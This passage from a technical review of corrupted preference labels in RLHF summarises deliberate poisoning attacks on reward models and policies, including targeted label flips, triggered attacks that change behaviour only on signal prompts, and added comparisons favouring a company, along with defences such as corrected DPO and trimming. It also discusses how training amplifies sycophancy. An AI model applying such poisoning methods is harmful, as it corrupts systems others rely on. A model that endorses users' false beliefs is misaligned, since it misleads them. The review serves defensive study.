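A simple calculation predicts the opposite of Wu's result. Suppose annotators split 55 to 45 on one pair and 95 to 5 on another. Reversing every label moves the first pair's fitted gap from 0.20 to −0.20 and the second's from 2.94 to −2.94. The linear theory makes the same prediction, because the part of a flip's gradient shift that opposes the clean weights is proportional to the pair's margin.

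The definition of "smallest margins" doesn't resolve the conflict, because the paper does not specify whether the margins were absolute or signed. If they were signed, the smallest ones belong to pairs whose recorded label contradicts the reward model, and flipping those labels would bring the data closer to the model's existing predictions.

In an earlier attack, however, flipping labels on closely scored pairs did less harm to the original goal, as the calculation would suggest. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues flipped 5% of a set of safety labels to make a model write longer answers. When they flipped only pairs that a clean reward model scored almost equally, 9.9% of the trained model's answers were harmful, compared with 16.7% without that limit.

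The two experiments differ in dataset, flip rate and outcome, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A neural network whose features change during training may also respond to errors in ways that the linear theory doesn't predict. But Wu's result lacks a convincing explanation and needs replication before developers treat errors on close calls as the most dangerous.

### Whether annotators notice a reversal

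Wu also tested whether people notice when someone else reverses their choice. Fifty participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF. After four of the 20 choices, Wu showed participants the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

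Participants who said nothing about the substitution had not always adopted the new choice. Their justifications described features of the response they had originally picked in 69 cases, described the substituted response in 42, and were too vague to match to either in 71. Language models did most of this sorting, so the counts are approximate.

The swaps did not corrupt any label, because they came after each participant had made a choice, and an ordinary labelling system would already have stored the original answer. The finding that 91% of swaps went unchallenged therefore does not estimate how many labels in real datasets are wrong. It also does not show that people would choose differently if asked again, which Wu leaves to future work.

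The experiment suggests that annotators would be poor at catching a reversal introduced later by a software fault or by someone with access to the data, so asking them to explain or confirm their recorded choices might miss most of the errors. This conclusion is tentative because participants saw only one response on the justification page, and someone who saw both side by side might notice more.

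The participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Wu takes this as a sign that the share of unstable labels may approach the level at which reward margins halve. But the figure measures agreement between different people, who may disagree because their preferences differ, not how stable any one person's choices are.

Many developers now use language models as annotators, so Wu ran a similar test on 15 models. After a model had chosen a response, the experimenter calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the experimenter instead argued that the other response was better, the median model switched 91% of the time. Removing the reasoning behind the first choice from the conversation made four models more likely to accept the false claim. For DeepSeek-R1,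 the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. As with the human participants, these reversals would affect a dataset only if the system recorded the answer from the later exchange.

### A scoring error in a public dataset

UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, rates several responses to each prompt for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Wu reports that a bug distorted its scores and that correcting them changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release.

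Despite the "nearly half" figure, the share of preference labels that were reversed could be well below half. A common way to turn such ratings into comparisons is to pair the top-rated response with another one picked at random, as Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) did in *PoisonBench*. Suppose the faulty ratings put response A first, and the corrected ratings rank C first, A second and B third. The preferred response has changed, but a label that records A as better than B is still correct.

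A bug of this kind probably does more harm than the same number of random flips, because it applies the same faulty rule to every record and its errors are less likely to cancel out. The case also shows that developers can train on a badly corrupted dataset for months without noticing, which fits Wu's finding that accuracy is an insensitive warning sign.

### Deliberate corruption

An attacker usually wants something specific, such as having the model mention a company or write longer answers. Wang and colleagues tried to make answers longer with an attack called RankPoison, which Kusaka and colleagues later tried to reproduce with fewer flipped labels. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tried to raise or lower the reward of a particular response. (The lead author is not the Wu of *Aligning to Illusions*.) Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues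 (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, added comparisons that favoured praise or criticism of a chosen company, organisation or group. Fu and colleagues altered existing records. In some tests they tried to make models mention a chosen name or topic, and in others they tried to make answers worse in a chosen respect.

| Study | What the researchers trained | Dataset | Corruption | Result on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
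| Wu and colleagues | Reward model, LLaMA-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF, 30,000 pairs | 0.3% of labels flipped | Target response outscored all others |
| Wu and colleagues | Policy, by RLHF | Same | 1% of labels flipped | Policy chose the target 93% of the time, up from under 1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Policy, LLaMA-7B with PPO | PKU-SafeRLHF, 330,000 pairs | 5% of labels flipped | Longer answers on 73% of prompts |
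| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reward model, FLAN-T5 XL | HH-RLHF (helpfulness), 44,000 pairs | 2,000 comparisons added | Target content beat the original winner in 88% of pairs, up from 22% |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 policies, by DPO | HH-RLHF | 3% of records altered | Mentions of the target rose by 1 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |

The 0.3% figure is the most striking because it is only about 90 labels. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the same responses appearing in many comparisons. If a response appears in 30 of the 30,000 comparisons, flipping those 30 labels corrupts only 0.1% of the dataset but every label that bears directly on that response. Rarely compared features are fragile in the linear theory for the same reason.

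The same attacks were much less effective in simulated robot control, where annotators' choices between short movement sequences determine the reward. With 10% of labels flipped, the attack success rate reached about 90% in one task but a little over 50% in two others. The language-model result also comes from a single training run, while the control experiments averaged results over five runs.

The success rate for the policy was 93% with 1% of labels flipped, 93.5% with 3% and 99% with 5%. Comparing these figures with the reward model's 100% at 0.3% does not reliably show whether some of the effect is lost when the policy is trained, because the two tests had different targets. The reward-model test promoted the lowest-scoring response in the dataset, while the policy test promoted one chosen at random, which may have been an easier target.

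RankPoison needed to flip a larger share of the labels. Flipping 5% raised the average answer length from 63 to 86 tokens (words or word fragments). Flipping 1% failed, and the poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean model on fewer than half the prompts. This may be because length varies in almost every comparison in the dataset, so many clean labels still affect what the reward model learns about length, while the reward of a single response depends on far fewer labels.

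The results in *PoisonBench* varied widely by model and target. With 3% of records altered, mentions of the target rose by less than 20 percentage points for half of the 22 models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the increase was 2 points for one target name and 78 for another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others, so size does not reliably protect a model.

These attacks were also meant to change the model's behaviour only when the prompt contained a particular signal. Nearly all the comparisons with that signal were therefore in the altered 3% of the dataset, so almost no clean labels contradicted the attack on those prompts.

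Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered records from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of how often the target appeared in responses. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour substantially. For Phi-2, a small model, the fitted line implies that altering 1% of the records multiplies mentions of a car company by about 2.6, but only from 0.07% of responses to 0.19%. The line fitted for Llama-3-8B with a politician as the target implies mentions in more than 100% of responses when 3% of the records are altered, so the relation cannot hold across the whole range.

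Baumgärtner and colleagues report adding comparisons equal to 4.6% of the original HH-RLHF dataset, which make up 4.3% of the enlarged dataset. They also added 1% to a larger dataset of Reddit preferences, and the resulting reward model preferred the target content to the original winner in 90% of pairs. But the clean reward model already did so in 65%, perhaps because a language model had written the new responses and they read well. The HH-RLHF result is better evidence that the added labels caused the change, because the clean model's rate there was only 22%.

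They then trained policies by repeated best-of-N selection, fine-tuning on the winning responses each time. One round doubled the frequency of the target content in most cases, and further rounds usually raised it more. Some of this effect came from the initial fine-tuning rather than the reward model, because the fine-tuning data also included the attackers' responses, which the model learned to imitate directly.

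### General damage from a narrow attack

A successful attack may leave overall reward-model accuracy almost unchanged. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that accuracy on clean HH-RLHF test pairs was 71.8% both before and after the attack. In the RankPoison experiment, the reward model's accuracy at identifying the safer response fell from 69.9% to 69.0%. A few thousand corrupted comparisons can change the reward for one kind of content, but few test pairs involve that content.

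Stable reward model accuracy does not guarantee that the policy is otherwise unharmed. Wang and colleagues also ran a less selective version of their attack, which flipped the labels of a random 5%, drawn from pairs where a flip would favour the longer response. The reward model's safety accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a point, yet the share of harmful answers from the trained policy rose from 7.4% to 13.7%. Accuracy is an average over test pairs, so it can stay high even when the reward model makes errors on a narrow set of responses that the policy exploits. The study gives only one figure for each condition, though, so some of the difference may be variation between training runs.

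The full RankPoison attack raised the share of harmful answers to 9.9%, as measured by a separate moderation model. The policy's average score from the clean reward model nevertheless rose slightly, from 2.54 to 2.69. The clean labels and the moderation model evidently reflect different criteria, and a study that evaluated the policy only with the clean reward model would have reported no harm.

In *PoisonBench*, when the prompt did not contain the signal, models usually mentioned the target at a rate within two percentage points of normal. When the prompt did contain it, the more vulnerable models became less helpful overall. Qwen-1.5-14B's responses beat the dataset's preferred responses on helpfulness 58% of the time after clean training, but only 26% to 51% of the time after the attacks. Phi-2, which barely responded to the attacks, showed no such decline. An attack meant to be narrow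 may therefore affect few prompts but still make the responses to those prompts less helpful overall.

Fu and colleagues also tested attacks meant to lower quality, again only on prompts with a signal. They reversed labels in 5% of UltraFeedback so that the response that was worse in one respect was marked as the preferred one. Helpfulness scores from another reward model fell by 21 to 58 points out of 100 across the 22 models, while honesty scores never fell by more than 12. One possible reason is that the responses in the dataset differed less in honesty, so the models would have learned less from the reversed labels.

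### Comparisons between the studies

Wu needed to flip 16% to 33% of labels at random to halve a reward model's average margin, while Wu and colleagues promoted a single response by deliberately flipping 0.3%, or 90 labels. These percentages are for different outcomes, so the roughly fifty- to hundredfold gap between them doesn't show how much more powerful targeted flips are. Promoting one response affects only a tiny part of the dataset, and the same 90 flips would have almost no effect on the average margin across all of it. A fair comparison would flip the same share of labels in the same dataset, once at random and once deliberately, and measure the same outcome.

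None of these policy experiments compares targeted flips with the same number of uniformly random ones. The random version of RankPoison comes closest, but all of its flips favour longer answers, so it is a less careful targeted attack. It raised average answer length from 63 to 74 tokens, and the full attack raised it to 86. The difference shows the benefit of choosing carefully among flips that favour longer answers, but it does not show how much flipping a uniformly random 5% of labels would have changed the length.

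The same percentage of corruption can describe different changes to the data, such as flipping 5% of labels, replacing 5% at random, adding 5% more comparisons or rewriting 5% of the responses. Success rates also measure different outcomes and have different baselines. RankPoison's 73% success rate is the share of prompts on which one model wrote a longer answer than another, which would be about half by chance if the two were equally verbose. A 93% success rate for promoting a response compares with a baseline below 1%.

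The size of the models also limits what the results can support. Most of the reward models have between 86 million and 8 billion parameters, and the largest policy in *PoisonBench* has 32 billion. Wu puts typical production reward models at 7 to 70 billion parameters or more. Gemma tolerated random flips better than DeBERTa, but the largest models in *PoisonBench* were often among the easiest to attack. Results from small models may therefore overstate the harm that random errors would do to larger models and understate the harm from deliberate attacks.

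## Training methods that limit the effect of corrupted labels

A developer who suspects some labels are wrong can change the training procedure without identifying the wrong ones. How much this helps depends on what the developer knows about the errors. The methods below assume the developer knows the rate of random flips, a limit on the corrupted fraction, or a limit on the number of flips.

### A known rate of random flips

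Suppose chance reverses every label with the same probability ε, and the developer knows ε. Chowdhury and colleagues train DPO on a corrected loss:

[(1 − ε) · (loss on the recorded label) − ε · (loss on the reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε).

Let a be the ordinary DPO loss on the clean label and b the loss on its opposite. The recorded label matches the clean one with probability 1 − ε, so the expected corrected loss is

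[(1 − ε)((1 − ε)a − εb) + ε((1 − ε)b − εa)] / (1 − 2ε)
= [(1 − ε)² − ε²]a / (1 − 2ε) = a.

The terms in b cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. On average, then, training minimises the same loss as it would with clean labels.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, write this loss in a form that is easier to interpret. Ordinary training codes a label as 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did. The corrected loss replaces these values with (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and −ε/(1 − 2ε), which are 1.75 and −0.75 at ε = 0.3. In the example of 100 labels split 70 to 30, random flips at this rate change the split to 58 to 42 on average. The corrected total for A is then 58 × 1.75 − 42 × 0.75 = 70, the same as its count before the flips.

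For a single pair, the correction changes only the size of the reward gap, because random flips already preserve its sign on average. The correction matters more when the reward model infers one gap from others. In the earlier example with responses P, Q, R and S, flipping 10% of labels shrank the largest gap the most, and the reward model ranked P above Q as a result. The correction restores all the gaps on average, so Q ranks above P again.

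The correction amplifies the noise along with the signal, so a developer still needs extra labels to compensate for random flips. It can also fail on small samples. If 19 of 20 labels favour A and the flip rate ε is 0.1, the corrected share for A is 106%, and the loss keeps falling as the fitted gap grows without limit. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by restricting the weights to a bounded region.

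Assuming too low a flip rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, and assuming too high a rate exaggerates every preference. If the labels that favor A 70 to 30 are clean but the developer assumes that 20% are flipped, the corrected share for A is 83% and the reward gap rises from 0.85 to 1.61. In the closed-form policy, this is like nearly halving β. If the developer assumes 30%, the corrected share is 100% and no finite reward gap fits it.

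Targeted flips cause a worse failure. If an attacker flips 30 of the labels that favour A, so that 40 labels favour A and 60 favour B, ordinary training gives B a lead of 0.41. A developer who correctly estimates that 30% of labels are wrong, but assumes the errors are random, would correct A's share to 25%, which increases B's lead to 1.10. In the gradient, the correction multiplies the effect of every flip by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 at ε = 0.3. This cancels the shrinkage caused by random flips but amplifies flips that all favour the same response.

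Developers rarely know how often annotators mislabel by mistake, but they do know the flip rate when they flip labels themselves. In randomised response, a method of protecting privacy, software reverses each answer with a fixed probability ε before anyone stores it, so no stored label reveals what a particular annotator preferred. Zhou and colleagues study what happens when an adversary also corrupts labels. If the adversary acts before the privacy step, the random flips weaken the attack, and correcting for those flips restores it to the strength it would have had without them. If the adversary acts afterwards, the flips don't weaken the attack, and the correction multiplies its effect by 1/(1 − 2ε).

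An experiment with GPT2-large, a small language model, tested corrupting the labels before and after the privacy step. It used 1,697 comparisons of financial choices that GPT-4o had written. Another language model compared the trained model's answers with those from before preference training. When the privacy step reversed 38% of labels and a further 10% were corrupted at random, the trained model won 64.4% of the time if the corruption came first and 58.6% if it came second. Some of this difference arises because corrupting first leaves about 40% of labels wrong, compared with 44% when corruption comes second.

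With privacy flips alone, corrected DPO won 65.8% of the time and ordinary DPO won 60.4%. At a flip rate of 48%, corrected DPO won 59.0% and ordinary DPO 55.4%. Each win rate is an average of five runs, and both differences are less than two standard errors, so the evidence for the correction is only suggestive. The researchers also report that corrected DPO did better with about 27% of labels deliberately reversed than ordinary DPO did with clean labels. The correction's unbiasedness cannot explain that result. The researchers compare the effect to label smoothing, a technique that discourages overconfident predictions, so some of the correction's apparent benefit may not come from undoing flips.

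Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the suboptimality of corrected DPO shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for log-linear policies, where n is the number of labels. Zhou and colleagues improved the bound to n^(−1/2) for the same method, so halving it takes four times as many labels instead of sixteen times as many.

### An arbitrary corrupted fraction

Mandal and colleagues assume that the developer knows an upper limit ε on the corrupted fraction and that the reward is linear in known features, but they assume nothing about how the adversary chooses what to corrupt. To learn the reward, their method first filters out comparisons with outlying features, because the adversary may also have rewritten responses. It then fits the reward weights, keeps the share 1 − ε of comparisons with the highest likelihood under those weights, refits, and repeats until the improvement is small.

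This trimming removes surprising labels, which can include honest ones. With 100 clean labels split 70 to 30 in favor of A over B and ε = 0.1, the trimmed fit can discard ten honest votes for B. That leaves a split of 70 to 20 and raises the reward gap from 0.85 to 1.25.

When the data cover every feature direction well, Mandal and colleagues optimise the policy against this trimmed reward. Otherwise, they build a confidence set of all rewards whose average log-likelihood is close enough to that of the trimmed fit. The permitted difference grows with ε so that the set still contains the true reward with high probability. They then choose a policy pessimistically: they score each policy by its advantage over a reference policy under the least favourable reward in the set, and train for the highest score. They need the reference policy because labels determine only differences in reward.

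Pessimism weakens the coverage requirement. Let S(π) be the pessimistic score of policy π, let π̂ be the policy with the highest score, and let π† be any policy that the developer would like to match. If the confidence set contains the true reward, then

true advantage of π̂ over the reference ≥ S(π̂) ≥ S(π†).

The loss relative to π† is therefore at most the true advantage of π† minus S(π†). This difference depends on how much the rewards in the set disagree about π†. The data must cover π† and the reference, but not π̂. The earlier bound for ordinary optimisation also required the data to cover whichever policy training found.

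However, pessimism can also keep a policy from learning a preference that annotators do hold. In the earlier dataset, six flips turned a 15 to 5 majority for admitting uncertainty into a 9 to 11 minority. A developer who allows for six flips cannot tell from either count what annotators preferred, so a pessimistic policy stays with the reference policy on this feature. This stops the attack from making the model avoid admitting uncertainty, but it also stops the model from learning to admit uncertainty from clean data.

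The table gives the guarantees for one response per prompt, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of features and c is the smallest value of p(1 − p), as in the curvature bound.

| Coverage assumption | Bound on suboptimality | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: the data vary by at least ξ in every feature direction | (√d/ξ) · ε · exp(√log(1/ε)) | d/ε² |
| Relative condition number: the target policy varies at most α times as much as the data in any direction | (d/c)√(αε) + d^(3/4)(αε)^(1/4) | d⁵/ε³ |
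| Generalised coverage ratio: the data cover the target policy's average features, with constant ν | ν · d^(3/2) · √ε | ν⁴d⁴/ε² |

These results show how the loss scales with ε, but they don't give usable limits for realistic models. With 100 features, the paper's assumptions keep every reward between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20. At 1% corruption, with α, ν and the omitted constants all set to 1, the last two bounds are about 50 and 100, and they require around 10¹⁶ and 10¹² comparisons. The uniform guarantee requires ξ to be at least 5ε, but ξ cannot exceed 4/d when feature vectors have length at most 1. With 100 features, it therefore applies only if less than about 0.8% of the data is corrupted.

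### Better rates for label corruption

Zhou and colleagues get better rates by studying an easier problem, in which the adversary can change labels but not responses and the model gives one response per prompt. They show that linear-reward RLHF and log-linear DPO both reduce to logistic regression on feature differences. A coverage coefficient then converts a bound on the error in the regression weights into a bound on suboptimality.

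Under uniform coverage, the part of their bound that comes from corruption is proportional to

ε/(c · λ_min),

where λ_min is again the smallest eigenvalue of the average of vvᵀ. The same combination appeared in the limit on how far flips move the policy. When the only problem is corruption and there is no privacy step, the method is ordinary maximum likelihood followed by choosing the highest-scoring response. The result therefore describes how well undefended training holds up and adds no new protection. It also suggests that, when only labels are corrupted and coverage is uniform, Mandal and colleagues' trimming is unnecessary for a bound proportional to ε.

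Under the weaker assumption about the relative condition number, pessimism is still necessary, and the corruption term grows with √ε instead of the fourth root of ε. The square root comes from the fit on the labelled data. Flipping a fraction ε of the 0/1 labels changes them by a root-mean-square amount of √ε across the dataset, and the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward gaps is at most √ε/c. In the dataset about clarity and admitting uncertainty, ε is 0.0006 and c is about 0.19, which gives a limit of 0.13. The actual error was 0.058.

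DPO has no pessimistic step, so its guarantee requires the data to cover every policy in the class, not just the one the developer wants to match. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard DPO cannot avoid this requirement.

Both of their rates contain 1/c, which grows exponentially with the largest reward gap. If gaps can reach 5, 1/c is about 150. Zhou and colleagues point out that this factor is missing from Mandal and colleagues' uniform-coverage bound and trace the omission to a reversed inequality. That bound's proof needed a lower limit on p(1 − p) to show that the loss curves sharply enough, but it used the upper limit of ¼. The loss curves very little where preferences are nearly certain, so the original proof understated how far corrupted labels could move the weights.

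A July 2026 version of Mandal and colleagues' paper adds a factor of exp(2L) to the theorem's bound, where L is the maximum length of a feature vector. This seems to repair the same gap, although the paper does not cite the criticism. Its introduction and summary table still give the bound without the new factor.

No one yet knows whether √ε is the best possible rate under weaker coverage. Zhou and colleagues note that the known lower bound is proportional to ε, so either a better method or a stronger lower bound may exist.

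### Removing high-impact comparisons

Yang and colleagues designed two DPO methods, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K, for a developer who knows only that an adversary flipped at most K labels. In log-linear DPO, flipping a label shifts the gradient by βv, so the methods give each comparison an impact score of β‖v‖. The score doesn't depend on which response the label favours, so an attacker cannot change it by flipping labels, and the developer can compute it before training.

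Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest, without identifying which labels are wrong. Soft-Trim-K keeps those K comparisons but reduces their weight. The comparison ranked r by score has weight exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), so the highest-scoring comparisons count least. The method approaches deletion as τ shrinks and ordinary DPO as τ grows.

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues compare the gradient of their method on attacked data with the gradient of ordinary DPO on the full clean dataset. The difference has two parts, one from deleting clean information and one from flips that survive the trimming. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the scores in order. For Trim-K,

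bias from trimming ≤ (K·s_(K+1) + s₁ + … + s_K)/n
surviving attack ≤ K·s_(K+1)/(n − K).

Suppose a dataset of 100 comparisons has ten with a score of 2 and ninety with a score of 0.5, and K is 10. Without a defence, flips can shift the average gradient by at most 10 × 2/100 = 0.20. Trimming reduces this limit to 10 × 0.5/90, or about 0.06, but may add a bias of up to 0.25.

This total is always larger than the limit for undefended DPO. With no defence, flips shift the gradient by at most (s₁ + … + s_K)/n, and the bound on the trimming bias already includes this same sum. The same is true of the corresponding bound for Soft-Trim-K. Trimming can still help if the deleted comparisons resemble the others, because the real bias is then far below its limit. But the guarantee computed from the scores alone never shows that trimming is better than no defence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that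 their theorem does not rank the methods.

The distance between the learned parameters and those of clean DPO is at most the total gradient difference divided by the curvature of the trimmed loss. This holds after any number of training steps if both runs start from the same point and stay within a bounded region. The KL divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of that distance. Deleting comparisons with large feature differences often also reduces the curvature, which loosens the bound further. Both methods can include the parameter penalty described earlier, which adds curvature but introduces its own bias.

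The main experiment used 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, 384 fixed features and β = 1. The attacks flipped 30% of labels, which the researchers describe as a stress test, and the defender knew how many labels were flipped. The table gives the KL divergence from the clean policy (lower is better), measured on sets of 100 candidate responses for each test prompt.

| Attack | No trimming | Soft-Trim-K | Trim-K |
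|---|---|---|---|
| Flips on the highest-impact comparisons | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
| Flips chosen to reach a target policy (all methods with a parameter penalty) | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.118 |

The first attack is the best case for Trim-K, because it flips the comparisons that Trim-K deletes. The remaining divergence of 0.018 probably comes more from losing 30% of the training data than from any flipped labels that Trim-K missed. Against the attack with a target policy, which the same researchers had designed earlier, trimming reduced the divergence by only 9% and soft trimming by 5%.

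This defence is harder to justify against smaller attacks. In tests on three datasets, the penalised versions stayed closer to the clean policy than ordinary DPO when attackers flipped 20% to 30% of labels. At lower rates, the bias from trimming and the penalty could outweigh the harm from the attack. The successful attacks on language models described earlier corrupted between 0.3% and 5% of the data, and at those rates Trim-K might do more harm than good. Setting K too low also voids the guarantee, while setting it too high discards more clean labels.

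Another weakness is that the impact score measures only the length of a feature difference, not its direction. In the dataset about clarity and admitting uncertainty, every comparison has the same score, so Trim-K with K = 6 would delete six comparisons more or less arbitrarily. Nearly all of them would concern clarity, so the six flips that reverse the weight on admitting uncertainty would almost certainly remain in the dataset.

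### Learning while labels arrive

An online learner repeatedly chooses a policy, observes a comparison and updates its reward estimate. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies this setting over n rounds, with one comparison per round. An adversary sees each clean label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most K labels. The learner knows an upper limit on K, and the reward is again linear in known features.

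Their method accounts for the feature direction of each comparison, which Trim-K ignores. Before seeing a label, the learner calculates how much it has learned about that direction from earlier comparisons. If it has learned little, the new label could have a large influence, so the learner reduces the label's weight. It then widens its confidence set to allow for K flipped labels and optimistically picks the policy with the highest value under any reward in that set. Optimism works online because trying an overrated policy produces new comparisons that can expose the mistake. A fixed dataset provides no such correction, which is why Mandal and colleagues use pessimism.

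The standard measure of online performance is regret, the total value lost over all rounds by not using the best policy from the start. Ni and Lai's bound, leaving out logarithms and lower-order terms, is

(d/c)√(n/q) + dK/(cq).

Here q is the share of worst outcomes over which their risk-sensitive objective averages the return, so q = 1 gives the ordinary expected return. Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 makes the first term about three times as large and the corruption term ten times as large, because an attack concentrated on rare bad outcomes has more effect on an average over those outcomes. The bound assumes that the learner knows how actions lead to new states, and Ni and Lai prove a longer version for learners that have to estimate this.

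The first term comes from learning from clean but noisy labels, and the second comes from corruption. With q = 1 and 100 flips in 10,000 rounds, √n and K are both 100, so the two terms are equal. If the number of flips stays at 100 while n rises to a million, the corruption term becomes minor. If the corrupted fraction stays at 1% instead, K rises to 10,000 while √n rises only to 1,000.

Dividing by n gives a bound on the average loss per round. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second becomes dε/c, which stays constant. The bound therefore does not guarantee that the learner reaches the best policy when an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of labels. The supplied limit on K also sets the size of the penalty, so a developer who cautiously chooses a high limit gets a weaker guarantee even if nobody flips a label. If the limit is zero, the method gives every comparison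 full weight.

No algorithm can avoid a loss of reward that grows in proportion to K. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time in one world, and B to A 70% of the time in another. In either world, an adversary who flips 20% of labels can make the recorded preferences split evenly. The learner then cannot tell the two worlds apart until the adversary has used all K flips, which takes about 5K rounds. During those rounds, any learner will choose the worse response at least half the time on average in at least one of the worlds. With a reward gap of 0.85, it loses about 2.1K in reward.

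An adversary who corrupts a constant fraction of labels can hide a small enough preference for as long as training lasts. For example, corrupting 1% of labels can make a 51 to 49 preference look like an even split. The learner then can't tell which of the two responses is better, so whichever policy it learns, its average loss is at least 0.02 per round, half the reward gap of 0.04, in one of the two possible cases. No amount of extra data removes this loss completely, online or offline. The bound of dε/c can be far larger than this loss, since it grows with the number of features and the largest reward gap.

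### What each guarantee measures against

Yang and colleagues compare Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K against the clean policy. Their result is not about reward. It does not require annotators to follow the Bradley-Terry model or any other rule, because they prove it by comparing training on two versions of the same dataset.

The other guarantees measure loss under a reward function, which seems closer to what developers want. Zhou et al. and Mandal et al. call this function r* and assume that annotators' uncorrupted choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with r* as the reward. Ni and Lai make a similar assumption for a broader family of preference models. The analysis of corrected DPO also relies on such a reward, although the correction itself only recovers the expected loss on clean labels.

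In these theorems, r* is the reward that generated the clean labels, so the bounds apply to the true objective only if those labels reflect it.

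## When uncorrupted labels point to the wrong objective

A user believes that antibiotics cure colds and asks which one to request. Response A agrees with the user, and response B corrects the mistake. 60% of annotators honestly prefer A because it is friendlier, although the true objective r* gives B a reward 1 higher than A. Nobody has corrupted a label, but a model trained on these labels will learn to agree with the user.

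### Three parts of the error

Unlimited honest labels would give A a fitted lead of ln(60/40), or 0.405. In a sample of 100 labels, chance might give A 64 votes and a lead of 0.575. If an attacker then flips five of the labels that favour B, the count becomes 69 to 31 and the lead grows to 0.800. A's true lead is −1, so the fitted gap is wrong by 1.80. This error has three parts:

r̃ − r* = (r̃ − r) + (r − r_∞) + (r_∞ − r*).

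r̃ is the reward fitted to the corrupted labels, and r is the reward fitted to the same labels before corruption. The clean-label reward r_∞ is the reward the same procedure would fit to unlimited uncorrupted labels. The equation applies to reward gaps.

In the example, corruption contributes 0.225, finite data 0.170 and misspecification 1.405. Finding the flipped labels would remove the corruption term, and collecting more labels would shrink the finite-data term. The misspecification term would still be 1.405 with K = 0.

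| Guarantee | Corruption | Finite data | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on drift from the clean policy, including Trim-K's | Bounded | Not covered | Not covered |
| Corrected DPO | Bounded for random flips at a known rate | Bounded | Assumed to be zero |
| Suboptimality and regret bounds of Mandal, Zhou, Ni and Lai and their colleagues | Bounded | Bounded | Assumed to be zero |

The bound of 2δ/(1 − γ) on lost value holds for reward errors from any source, so it applies to all three parts. It doesn't limit how large any of them can be.

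### A bias that annotators share

Optimisation amplifies a shared bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how much more often training makes a model endorse a user's false belief. Let p be the probability that the reference policy agrees with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the others. (The paper writes β for the inverse of the β used here.) The closed-form policy changes the probability of agreeing by

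p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, unlimited honest labels produce a policy that agrees 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98.3% at β = 0.1.

Agreement rises at large β if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections, but at small β a few responses with unusually high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0.2, while 99% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 1. If agreement starts at 50%, it falls to 45% at β = 1 but rises to 97% at β = 0.1. A developer who compared only average rewards would expect it to fall in both cases.

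Shapira and colleagues also remark that a reference policy confident in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. This holds only for mild optimisation. For example, if the reference policy agrees in one of every thousand responses and agreeing earns 1 more unit of reward, the trained policy agrees 96% of the time at β = 0.1.

In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and the size and sign of this bias predicted which way behaviour moved. The researchers injected some of the bias themselves, so the experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for how biased ordinary annotators are. On annotator bias, *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading assistants and a measurable tendency in human preference data to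 favour agreement with the user over accuracy. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that RLHF can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the comparison data.

Counting flipped labels does not detect a bias that annotators share, because each label still records what the annotator preferred. Defences against flipped labels can even strengthen that bias. Suppose 60 of 100 labels favour A and 40 favour the correction. With an assumed corruption rate of 10%, Mandal and colleagues' trimmed fit can discard ten of the 40 uncorrupted labels for the correction, which raises A's lead in learned reward from 0.405 to 0.693.

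Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above the reference policy's rate. In the antibiotics example, the penalty is 0.405. A developer applying it must know which prompts contain false beliefs and which responses endorse them, and preference labels don't record either. Length is harder to treat this way. In Wu's experiment, longer responses tended to get higher rewards even with clean labels. Some longer answers are better, though, and a developer cannot tell from the labels alone how much of this tendency is bias.

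### Annotators who want different things

Suppose specialists and beginners compare a detailed explanation of a tax rule with a simple one. Specialists prefer the detailed explanation 80% of the time, and beginners prefer it 30% of the time. Everyone labels honestly, and the reference policy gives each explanation half the time.

| Specialists among the annotators | Labels for the detailed explanation | Fitted gap | Policy gives the detailed explanation (β = 0.1) |
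|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.405 | 98.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | −0.405 | 1.7% |

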